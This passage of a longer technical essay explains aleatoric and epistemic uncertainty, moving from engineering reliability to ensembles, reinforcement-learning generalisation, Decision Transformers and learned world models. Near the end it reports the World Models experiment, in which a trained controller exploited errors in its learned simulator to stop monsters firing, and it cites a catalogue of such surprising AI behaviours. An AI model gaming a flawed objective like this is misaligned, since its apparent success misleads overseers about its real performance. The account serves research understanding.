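The bettor who can't see a particle's position and the traveller who has no gauge for the flood surge both lack information, but someone can build a gauge for the surge. In classical mechanics, as Colbeck and Renner note, all uncertainty comes from not knowing the exact state of the system. A coin's speed and rotation largely determine how it lands, and a camera can record them without changing the toss. No theorem like Colbeck and Renner's rules out better predictions of coin tosses, weather or drug reactions. Before 2002 doctors could not tell which patients would react to abacavir, but no law of physics prevented a genetic test.

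Even when no theorem rules out better predictions, we may not get them. Doctors still can't predict which carriers of the gene will react, and small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they spoil a long forecast. But these limits depend on instruments, data and computing power, which can all improve.

Quantum devices can also have ordinary noise, which someone with more information could predict. Colbeck and Renner's theorem applies to pure states, in which the wave function contains everything quantum mechanics allows anyone to know about the particle. If a machine instead emits particles with spin up or spin down according to a stored list, an outsider sees a 50–50 mixture, but anyone with the list can predict every result. Similarly, someone who holds the other half of an entangled pair can predict the particle's result by measuring their half first.

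## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning

Outside quantum theory, whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic usually depends on the model. The words come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge, and machine learning researchers took them partly from structural engineering. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) lists a paper by two engineers among the works that brought the distinction into machine learning. It also proves that the field's usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual way of measuring it.

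### What engineers meant by the terms

The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that the label also depends on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. Two engineers can label the strength of the same beam differently and both be right if only one of them has the equipment to test it.

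The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that the two often occur together and interact, and give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves as records accumulate.

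### Why backups can fail together

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other. This matters most for backups.

Suppose two cables support a platform, and either could hold it alone. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a storm. If the failures are independent, both cables fail in one storm in 10,000.

Now suppose that both cables, like the 1,000 bridges, come from one batch of steel, and there is a 10 percent chance that the batch is poor. A good cable fails 0.1 percent of the time and a poor one 9.1 percent, so the average is still 1 percent. But the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 1 in 1,200. In general, if p is a cable's probability of failure once the quality of the steel is known, then:

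P(both fail) = (average of p)² + variance of p

An engineer who treats the 1 percent as a separate chance in each cable misses the variance, and the error grows with the number of cables.

| Number of cables | All fail, if independent | All fail, if the steel is a shared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 146,000 |

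TU Delft's *System Reliability* states that, in general, positive dependence between failures makes a redundant system more likely to fail. If the platform needed both cables, the shared unknown would instead lower its failure rate slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92 percent of storms, because the cables would more often fail in the same storm, leaving fewer storms with any failure.

With a single cable, it makes no difference whether the engineer attributes the 1 percent to chance or to ignorance. With several, the choice can change the design. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013) found this in a method for calculating safety margins, where the right label for many inputs is unclear. It concluded that the advice from such an analysis is unlikely, in general, to stay the same when inputs are relabelled. The US National Academies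 questioned whether earthquake hazard studies need the distinction at all, since it depends so much on the models selected. An engineer can avoid much of the trouble by including the shared unknown in the model, as is done here with the steel's quality, so that the calculation gives the same answer under either label.

### The entropy formula

Machine learning researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy. For an outcome Y with several possible values y, the entropy is:

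H(Y) = −Σ P(y) · log P(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Let J be a latent variable, which is another name for a hidden one. Total uncertainty then divides into two parts:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | J)] + I(J; Y)

The first part, the aleatoric term, is the average uncertainty about Y that would remain after learning J. The second, the epistemic term, is the mutual information between J and Y, which is how much learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y on average. In machine learning, J is usually the model's unknown parameters, and every term is calculated given the data so far.

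The abacavir trial shows how the formula works when J is whether a patient carries the gene variant. In the control group, uncertainty about whether a patient would have a confirmed reaction was 0.125 nats. Knowing whether the patient carried the variant would have reduced this to an average of 0.039 nats, all of it among carriers. The other 0.086 nats, about two thirds of the total, was epistemic relative to a model that includes the variant. Entropy doesn't measure how bad a reaction is, so these figures aren't enough for a doctor to decide whether to prescribe.

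To estimate the two terms, researchers often train an ensemble, a group of neural networks that differ in their random starting values or training data. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the networks to doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic if the doctors are confident but contradict each other. Averaging their opinions gives the same 50–50 prediction in both cases, but only the second suggests that a better-informed doctor might be able to settle the diagnosis.

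### A bit that the training data cannot reveal

Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can explain away, which is the most cited definition in deep learning. Young gives a simple counterexample.

The input X is either 0 or 1. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At X=0, every label is a fair coin flip independent of J. At X=1, the label is J. All the training data come from X=0, and the learner has to predict the label at X=1.

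Any sequence of coin flips at X=0 is equally likely whether J is 0 or 1, so even after a million flips the learner's probability that J is 1 stays at one half. Its uncertainty at X=1 therefore stays at log 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty at X=1, so the aleatoric term is zero. All the uncertainty is epistemic, and a single observation at X=1 would remove it.

This uncertainty is therefore epistemic under the formula but not under the definition, which covers only uncertainty that more training data would reduce. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty according to what would reduce it. More data of the same kind reduces "sample-reducible" uncertainty, while only data from a different source reduces "mechanism-reducible" uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when J is known.

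The contrast remains when the label is somewhat noisy. Suppose the label at X=1 matches J only 90 percent of the time. The total uncertainty there is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is now aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. Ten observations at X=1 reduce the epistemic part to below about 0.006 nats, while any number of observations at X=0 leaves it unchanged.

The problem persists even when a small fraction of the training examples come from X=1. If one in a million does, the epistemic part of the uncertainty will eventually vanish, but at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 examples. This is a practical problem because an enormous dataset can still contain almost nothing about the situation that matters.

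More training data can even increase the epistemic term. In a second example, Young compares two candidate models that agree wherever there are training data and differ outside that range. As the number of data points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at a point just outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The added data gave no evidence about which candidate was right, but they made both candidates' predictions more precise, which made the difference between those predictions clearer.

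### What the mistake costs

The hidden bit J can determine whether an action is catastrophic. A chemical company has run a process many times in an old reactor (X=0) and wants to run 200 batches in a new one (X=1). If J is 0, each batch gains 10 units of utility. If J is 1, the first batch destroys the new reactor, which loses 1,000 units and ends production. A small trial in the new reactor would safely reveal J.

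| What the company does | Value over 200 batches |
|---|---|
| Treats the 50 percent as fresh chance in every batch, and never runs | 0 |
| Runs without a trial | 500 |
| Collects more records from the old reactor, then runs | 500, minus the cost of the records |
| Tries the new reactor safely, then runs if J is 0 | 1,000, minus the cost of the trial |

A company that wrongly treats the uncertainty as a new random draw for each batch values each one at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495 and gives up a profitable process. A company that expects ordinary data to resolve the uncertainty pays for records that are worth nothing here, then faces the same 50 percent chance of disaster. If the loss were 10,000, running without a trial would be worth −4,000, but the trial would be worth up to 1,000.

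### When an ensemble agrees

The company would have little need for a theorem if its software could identify worthwhile trials, which ensembles are meant to do. The usual measure of disagreement among an ensemble's networks is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, which has the same form as the epistemic term.

Young trained groups of eight small networks on the noisy version of the two-region example. Each training task had its own hidden bit, and the network had to predict the label at X=1 after seeing 12 coin flips from X=0. Disagreement among the networks was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The true epistemic value stayed at 0.368 nats, about a thousand times the final disagreement.

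The networks agreed because each had learned the prediction with the best average score. That prediction was 50 percent, since their inputs did not show which bit applied. If the ensemble represented the uncertainty about J correctly, half the networks would predict 10 percent and half would predict 90 percent, but training for accuracy removes that spread.

This failure doesn't by itself make the dangerous action look safe. A company that weighs outcomes by the networks' 50 percent still calculates an expected loss of 495 for the first batch. But it no longer has a sign that the 50 percent reflects its ignorance of a fact it could find out. The danger is greater if its software allows an action whenever the networks agree.

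Ensemble disagreement can also overstate uncertainty. Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 parameters each on only 20 data points. Many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, so each trained model still depended partly on its random starting values. The variance of the predictions grew with the square of the scale of those starting values, changing by a factor of about 100,000 over the range tested, on the same data. The reported variance was correct only when the starting scale happened to match the true spread of the parameters.

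Most working ensembles lie between these two cases, so the results don't show that disagreement is always useless. Heiss and colleagues report that it is typically higher for unfamiliar inputs, as it should be. But they agree that its size depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, which people usually choose for other reasons. They propose scaling each network's own uncertainty by one number and the disagreement by another after training. On text classification tasks, this improved the standard score for probability predictions by up to 15 percent.

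The adjustment needs test cases with known answers. If these come only from X=0, they contain no information about J, and there is little to scale up when the disagreement is near zero. Young notes that the hedged prediction of 50 percent also passes every calibration test, because it is right half the time over many tasks.

Young offers a partial check. If training data cannot reveal J, the epistemic term never falls as the data accumulate, so a clear fall shows that ordinary data can help. In simulations, the check detected all ten runs where ordinary data could help and gave no false alarms in ten where they could not. However, it requires someone to know the possible values of J and their probabilities in advance. A term that stays flat is also weak evidence that ordinary data cannot help, because the learner might be slow.

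### Adding a feature moves the line

A feature is a piece of information that a model uses to make predictions, and adding one is the machine-learning version of a refinement. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses a house's price and size to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and size have different outcomes, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. Adding location as a feature explains much of the difference and lowers the aleatoric uncertainty.

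The same step can raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more probabilities to estimate from the same data. Suppose we have records of 1,000 houses in ten price bands, with 100 houses in each. If half the houses in a band sold within a month, the estimated probability of a sale within a month has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Splitting each band into 50 neighbourhoods leaves two houses per group, and the standard error rises to about 35 points.

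The problem is milder for abacavir. The trial's control group gave an estimate of the average risk of a confirmed reaction that was accurate to within about 1 percentage point, but it included only 48 carriers, so the estimate of their risk could be off by about 14 points either way. The refined model makes much more useful predictions, but its probabilities are less certain.

In an extreme case, a new feature can turn all the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Young takes two independent fair bits, J and the outcome Y, and a sensor that shows only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing J would not help predict Y, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about Y are aleatoric. The reading alone does not improve the prediction, but anyone who also knew J could now work out Y exactly, so all 0.693 nats become epistemic.

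If an agent's model is correct, a new feature cannot raise total uncertainty on average, but it can lower the total or move some of it between the aleatoric and epistemic categories.

### Are two categories enough?

Results like these have led some researchers to doubt the distinction. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) summarises the dispute. Bickford Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that two categories cannot express all the differences that matter. They proposed defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow, and then asking how much new data should reduce that loss. Sale and colleagues (2026), by contrast, hold that the distinction is sound and blame its apparent failures on "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

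Alamri and colleagues think researchers need not argue over which measure is correct. Once someone has chosen a model and a loss function, which sets the penalty for each wrong prediction, the measures follow. A logarithmic penalty gives the entropy formula. A squared penalty gives a version based on variance, which Haußmann and colleagues write with θ for the unknown parameters:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

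The share of uncertainty that counts as epistemic depends on the measure. For the abacavir control group, with the gene in place of θ, it is 46 percent with this formula and 68 percent with entropy, even though the patients and the test are the same.

Alamri and colleagues also add a term for the gap between the model and reality, which neither category covers. If every network in an ensemble is certain of the same wrong answer, the aleatoric and epistemic terms are both zero. Nobody can calculate the added term from the networks' predictions alone.

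Haußmann and colleagues keep the two categories but trace epistemic uncertainty to several causes with different remedies. Better training reduces the variation between runs of the same algorithm, and more data reduces the effect of a small sample. Neither helps if the model has the wrong form, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. If conditions change after training, the remedy is usually data from the new conditions, which is close to what Young calls changing the mechanism.

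Young's example is consistent with the entropy formula, which correctly classes the hidden bit as something a better-informed observer could know. But the example shows that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink when the learner collects more of the same data. A defender can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data. Young accepts that most researchers would say this if asked, but points to programs that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more ordinary data, and to an estimator whose formula makes the uncertainty decline with sample size. Whatever their designers believe, these programs would waste the chemical company's money. The distinction is safe to use if one states which variable is hidden and which observations are possible.

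### Training on too few environments

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the learner has to act rather than just predict. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. It usually trains in a limited set of environments and then has to work in new ones.

Their first example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so using the map is the optimal policy. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better, although that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

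The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the robot can observe everything it needs, but it hasn't seen enough maps to learn what they mean. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. In an epistemic POMDP, the agent cannot see which environment it is in, out of all those consistent with its training. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the agent's prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected reward in this problem equals its expected reward in the new environment.

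The environment stays the same throughout an episode, like the crack in the pier, so an agent can learn from its mistakes, but agents trained with standard algorithms often don't. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to label pictures of clothing, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and up to 20 guesses per picture. On the training pictures, the best policy is to name the correct label at once, and the agent learned to give one fixed label per picture. On a new picture, if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses.

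Suppose the evidence makes a picture 80 percent likely to be a shirt and 20 percent likely to be a coat. Always guessing "shirt" leads to an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong guesses. Guessing "shirt" and then "coat" reduces the average to 0.2. An agent that can't remember its guesses does best by choosing labels at random, in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. It therefore guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and averages about 0.8 wrong guesses.

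### When the best policy is optimal nowhere

A policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. In one proof by Ghosh and colleagues, an action gains 1 in most environments and loses a large amount in a few. If it gains 1 in 99 percent of them and loses 500 in the rest, its average value is −4.01 per step. An agent without memory does better by choosing at random between this action and doing nothing than by always taking it, and better still by always doing nothing.

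In another proof, the best policy is optimal in none of the environments. The agent is equally likely to be in environment A or environment B, and has three actions:

| Action | In A | In B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't know where it is and can't remember what happened before should hedge by staying, even though it would always use one of the switches if it knew. No method that only chooses between the best policy for A and the best policy for B will find this hedge, because both policies always use a switch.

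The answer changes if the agent can remember its rewards. It could then try switch 1 once, losing 0.5 on average, and gain 1 at every later step because it would know which environment it was in. But if the loss were 500 instead of 2 and ended the episode, one try would lose 249.50 on average, and staying would be best unless the agent expected to continue for about 500 more steps.

### The binary tree

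The best policy for a forgetful agent is often random, but adding some randomness to whatever the agent has learned can still fail badly. Many standard algorithms add it by rewarding the agent for varying its actions. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a maze shaped like a binary tree.

The agent starts at the top and turns left or right at each level. The goal is at the far left or far right of the bottom row, with equal probability. If the agent lands anywhere else on the bottom row, it gets nothing and goes back to the top. It can see its position but can't remember earlier attempts.

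An agent that always turns left succeeds immediately in half the mazes and never in the others. The best policy is to choose a direction at random at the top and then keep going that way, which succeeds on half of all attempts. An agent with some randomness at every level also makes the right choice at the top half the time, but it must then avoid a wrong turn at every level below.

| Policy | Success per attempt, 10 levels | Average attempts, 10 levels | Average attempts, 50 levels |
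|---|---|---|---|
| Random at the top only | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Random at the top, 10% wrong turns below | 19% | 5.2 | 349 |
| Random at every level | 0.1% | 1,024 | About 10¹⁵ |

The agent is uncertain only about which side the goal is on, and randomness helps only where the goal's side matters. An agent with memory needs no randomness. It can try the far left first and then the far right, which takes 1.5 attempts on average.

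### From the theory to working systems

An exact solution would require the agent to consider every environment consistent with its training, which is rarely feasible. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP, which trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four is likely to choose, because the best hedge may be an action that most of them rarely choose.

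LEEP was tested on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, training on 200 levels and testing on new ones. It clearly beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm's test performance fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty did better than the standard algorithm but worse than LEEP, so LEEP's gain did not come only from having four policies.

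Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that LEEP's four policies only crudely represent all possible environments. Young's later result suggests a further limit. The policies differ because they train on different selections of the same levels. If a hidden variable has no effect in any of those levels, no selection will provide information about it, and the four policies may agree for the same reason Young's networks did.

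Later work has also applied the idea of reducible uncertainty to language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, observe that most methods use a model's uncertainty only to decide whether to reject its answer. Often the model could ask the user a question instead. They treat a clarification C as an experiment, and measure the uncertainty about an answer Y to a request x that it would remove:

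H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C)]

If a request has four equally likely meanings, each with a different answer, the uncertainty is 1.386 nats. A question that rules out two of them removes 0.693 nats. Some earlier researchers calculated this quantity and called it aleatoric because it came from the wording of the request, not from the model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, yet those researchers also proposed asking the user to clarify. They define uncertainty as epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it, so the ambiguity is epistemic while the user can still answer and effectively aleatoric after that.

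## Agents that plan as if luck were under their control

An agent in an epistemic POMDP does badly if it never learns a fact it could have found out. It can also make the opposite mistake and plan as if it will know something nobody can know in time, such as how a coin will land. It then overrates risky actions, because it expects to take them only when they will turn out well.

### Planning in hindsight

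Programs that plan for worlds without chance are fast and well developed, so researchers have tried to use them in uncertain worlds. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) tested one method in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*. For each action it could take now, the planner generates many possible futures, each with every random event fixed in advance. It finds the best plan for each future, averages the plans' values, and takes the action with the highest average.

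Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that this method can overestimate what the best real policy would earn, but not underestimate it. The reason is the inequality behind Good's theorem, except that here the estimate includes the value of information that the planner never receives.

Suppose the bridge has no flood gauge and is an hour's walk from the traveller's home, and the walk there reduces utility by 1. In 99 percent of the imagined futures there is no surge, and the best plan is to walk there and cross. In the rest, the best plan after the walk is to turn back. The planner therefore values setting out at 0.99 × 4 − 1 = 2.96, and the traveller leaves home. At the bridge, the planner has to value the crossing itself, which is worth −1.04, so the traveller turns back after losing 1. A traveller who replans every morning will repeat the useless trip and lose 100 over 100 days. If the bridge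 had a gauge, 2.96 would be correct and the trip would be worth making.

The planner never takes the dangerous crossing in this example. Its mistake comes one step earlier, when it gives up reward to reach a decision that it wrongly expects to make with extra information.

Planning in hindsight often works well anyway. Yoon, Fern and colleagues report that their planner beat several rivals on many problems, though they also give examples where it goes wrong. In *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, Yoon, Ruml and colleagues call the method's success surprising and say its main drawback is the computing time it needs. Overestimates do no harm unless they change which action looks best, and many test problems involve little randomness. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues measured the randomness of six kinds of task from a 2011 planning competition on a scale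 from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). Four of the six scored below 0.05, and the other two averaged 0.18 and 0.23.

A planner can also be too pessimistic about what it will learn. Some planners choose a fixed sequence of actions, as if they could not react to what they see on the way. This underestimates the value of the best real policy, just as planning with hindsight overestimates it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task in which the agent could give up reward to reduce how much it needed to react to its surroundings. A fixed-sequence planner did so and earned 0.33, while one that accounted for future reactions earned 1.

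### Imitating the winners

An agent can learn the same optimism from data. A Decision Transformer is a neural network trained on records of past episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward the episode went on to earn. A user then enters a high return, and the network chooses the actions that usually came before such a return in the records.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how planning as if luck were under the agent's control fails in a gambling task with three actions. One action is safe and always pays 1. A mild gamble pays 1 half the time, but its large losses bring its average to −2.5. A wilder gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The records come from an agent that chose among the three at random.

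Suppose someone asks the trained network for a return of 1. By Bayes' rule, the share of such episodes that came from the mild gamble is:

P(gamble | return of 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The network therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17, although it would always get 1 if it never gambled.

More data doesn't help, because one third is the correct value for what the network learned to predict. The episodes that earned 1 exclude every lost gamble, so every gamble among them won. Similarly, a traveller who asked only people who had made it across the bridge would hear that every crossing gained 4.

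The size of the error depends on how the agent that made the records behaved. If that agent took the mild gamble 90 percent of the time and the safe action 10 percent, the network would gamble 82 percent of the time and average −1.86.

### Which goals an agent can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about when this kind of training works. Assume unlimited data and a network that reproduces the frequencies in the records exactly. The agent can then reliably reach a goal that appears in the records if and only if, at every step t:

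P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, the episode reached the goal)

Here s stands for states and a for actions. The condition means that once we know what the agent did, learning that the episode reached its goal gives us no more information about how chance events turned out.

The goal "earn a return of 1" fails the test because the mild gamble wins half the time overall, but every time among episodes that earned 1. The goal "take an action that earns 1 on average" passes because the agent's choice of action carries no information about its luck. In a world without chance, every goal passes. According to Paster and colleagues, this hid the problem, since most of the standard benchmarks for such agents used simulated robots and Atari games with little or no randomness.

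Their remedy, called ESPER, replaces the return in the records with an average return from which the luck has been removed. It has three stages:

1. One neural network sorts the episodes into groups, while a second tries to use the group labels to predict what the environment will do next. Training adjusts the labels until they no longer help the second network. The labels must still help to predict the agent's actions, or the first network could simply put every episode in one group.
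2. ESPER calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains an agent as before, but with the group's average in place of the episode's own return.

In the gambling task, the groups should correspond to the three actions. Wins and losses from the same gamble are then in the same group, and someone who asks for a return of 1 gets the safe action.

### Results on three tasks

The second task was Connect Four, against an opponent that had a 20 percent chance of ignoring the rightmost column. Some of the records came from a player who dropped every piece in that column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block it. The third task was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the agent earned 1 for making a tile worth 128. Paster and colleagues also tested conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the average return of each action. The best possible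 average return was 1 on every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain. The paper's results table gives 0.80, but according to its text, the agent never averaged more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of games.

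In the game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, made no difference to the Decision Transformer, while ESPER came closer to whatever return the researchers requested. Conservative Q-learning solved the gambling task without a special remedy because it never discards the episodes in which the gamble lost. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and the adversarial training of its two networks can be sensitive to their settings.

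Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER does not allow for rewards that are themselves random. They add that two very different behaviours may have the same average return, and an agent given only that number will mix them. They instead give the agent a summary of the rest of the episode, trained to exclude all information about luck. Their principle is to maximise over actions and average over chance.

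In one test by Yang and colleagues, the better of two slot machines pays out with probability 1 − p and the worse one with probability p, but only a fraction p of the recorded plays use the better machine. If p is 0.1, each machine accounts for 9 wins in every 100 recorded plays. An agent that imitates the winning plays therefore picks each machine half the time and wins 50 percent of its plays. Their method gets close to the best possible rate, 90 percent.

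### When copying success helps

A success rate of 50 percent is far below the best rate but far above the 18 percent in the records. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves more generally that an agent's success rate never falls if it copies exactly the actions that came before success.

The gain depends on how much the choice of action matters in the records, which Russo calls action-influence:

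Action-influence = (standard deviation of the success rate across actions / average success rate)²

For the two slot machines, this is (0.24 / 0.18)², or about 1.78. With only one decision to make, the success rate rises by exactly that proportion, here about 178 percent, from 18 to 50 percent. In Russo's own example, the machines succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and are chosen equally often. Copying successes there raises the rate only from 50 to 50.005 percent, one hundredth of the possible gain.

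In Russo's analysis, copying success fails because it hardly changes the policy. Measuring how far the new policy has moved from the old one can reveal this without new trials. The proof covers only exact copying, so a network trained on limited data may still do worse.

The guarantee also requires "success" to mean what the user wants. Defining success as a high return often fails this requirement, as another example from Yang and colleagues shows. One action returns 100 with a probability of 1 percent and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The other always returns 10. Suppose the records contain each action equally often, and an agent copies the successes under each of three definitions of success.

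| What counts as success | Share taking the sure 10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| (Original records) | 50% | 5.5 |
| A random draw, with probability return/100 | 91% | 9.2 |
| A return of at least 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| A return of 100 | 0% | 1.0 |

The random draw makes the success rate proportional to the average return, so Russo's guarantee applies. A threshold of 10 does better still, because it separates the two actions more sharply. A threshold of 100 makes the agent do worse than the behaviour in the records it learned from. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 slot machines, where one is reliably good and the others are mediocre and erratic. Raising the threshold helps at first, but raising it further favours machines that are bad on average and occasionally pay a lot.

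This matters because developers now use the method widely to train language models. They collect a model's successful answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, and train the model to imitate them. Writing an answer involves no outside luck, since each new piece of text is added to what is already there. Russo shows that in such cases the imitator will meet the same states that appear in the successful records. When outside luck is involved, the records also contain lucky events, and an agent that imitates the actions "cannot re-create the luck". A language model that negotiates with people or trades in a market faces this problem.

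### A game in which the monsters never fired

Decision Transformers have no explicit model of the world, but an agent that trains inside a learned model can go wrong in a related way if the model leaves out chance events in the real world. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

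They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. The second network, their world model, gave probabilities for several possible continuations, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the world model and tested it in the real game.

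A setting called temperature controlled how randomly the model picked a continuation. At 0.10, the imitation was almost deterministic.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any behaviour earned a nearly perfect score, so training did not favour dodging. In the real game, the controller scored slightly below random play, which averaged 210.

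The controller could also exploit the model's mistakes. In early trials, it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made half-formed fireballs vanish. These tricks don't exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber say they made this easier by letting the controller see the model's internal state, which is like letting a player read the game's memory.

More randomness made these tricks unreliable, and the real score rose to 1,092, above the best earlier result of 820. When randomness increased further, the imitation became too hard to learn from and the average score fell, although scores varied much less.

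The extra randomness helped because a plan that depends on one particular error in the model rarely survives much noise. It did not make the model more accurate. At high temperatures, fireballs wandered more than they do in the real game, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. Scores inside the model could not be used to choose the right amount of noise, because the setting that scored highest there scored lowest in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing in the real game. For harder tasks, they propose sending the trained agent back into the real environment to collect new data, then retraining the model on that data.

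The experiment is old, but newer systems can have the same problem. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the experiment in *AI Finds A Way* as one of 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They argue that large models trained on internet data have not removed such failures and can make them worse.

### Randomness that learned models miss

In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) tested how well newer agents cope with chance. They added several kinds of uncertainty to four Atari games, then trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, that learn a world model and use it to improve their policy. They trained each agent three times per setting, for 100,000 steps (about two hours of play) each time.

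In the brick-breaking game Breakout, hits randomly failed to count a quarter of the time. In Boxing, the two fighters occasionally swapped colours at random. In the setting with hidden information, the ball was hidden for most of its path in Breakout, and the opponent was hidden 70 percent of the time in Boxing. In the setting where the rules changed, the game ran normally for 300 steps and then hid the same item.

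| Change to the game | Breakout: DreamerV3 | Breakout: STORM | Boxing: DreamerV3 | Boxing: STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 24.2 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| 30% of actions replaced at random | 8.7 | 9.2 | 39.3 | 29.5 |
| Random events | 13.8 | 16.4 | 43.0 | 54.7 |
| Rules change during play | 14.9 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 22.4 |
| Hidden ball or opponent | 10.7 | 12.1 | 56.5 | 52.7 |

Even a perfect player would score less in a harder game, so these drops in score do not prove that the agents misjudged chance. Barsainyan and colleagues therefore examined the world models directly. They used Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks, with a 0.1 percent chance that the robber would jump to another city. They repeated one action for 1,000 steps and compared the variance of the actual outcomes with the variance each model predicted.

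The jumps raised the true variance by 299 units in DreamerV3's test and 324 in STORM's, but the predicted variance rose by only 0.005 and 0.012. Both models predicted almost the same spread of outcomes as in the ordinary game. The paper's conclusion describes this as a 300-fold underestimate, but 300 is the difference between the variances, not their ratio. The measurement rests on few events, because the jumps happen only a few times in 1,000 steps.

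A higher temperature would not necessarily correct such a model. It helped in the fireball game because the model had learned that monsters sometimes fire but was not sampling that outcome. If a model gives an event zero probability, raising the temperature will not make the event appear in its samples. In the traveller example, every crossing is worth 4 under a model that leaves out the surge.

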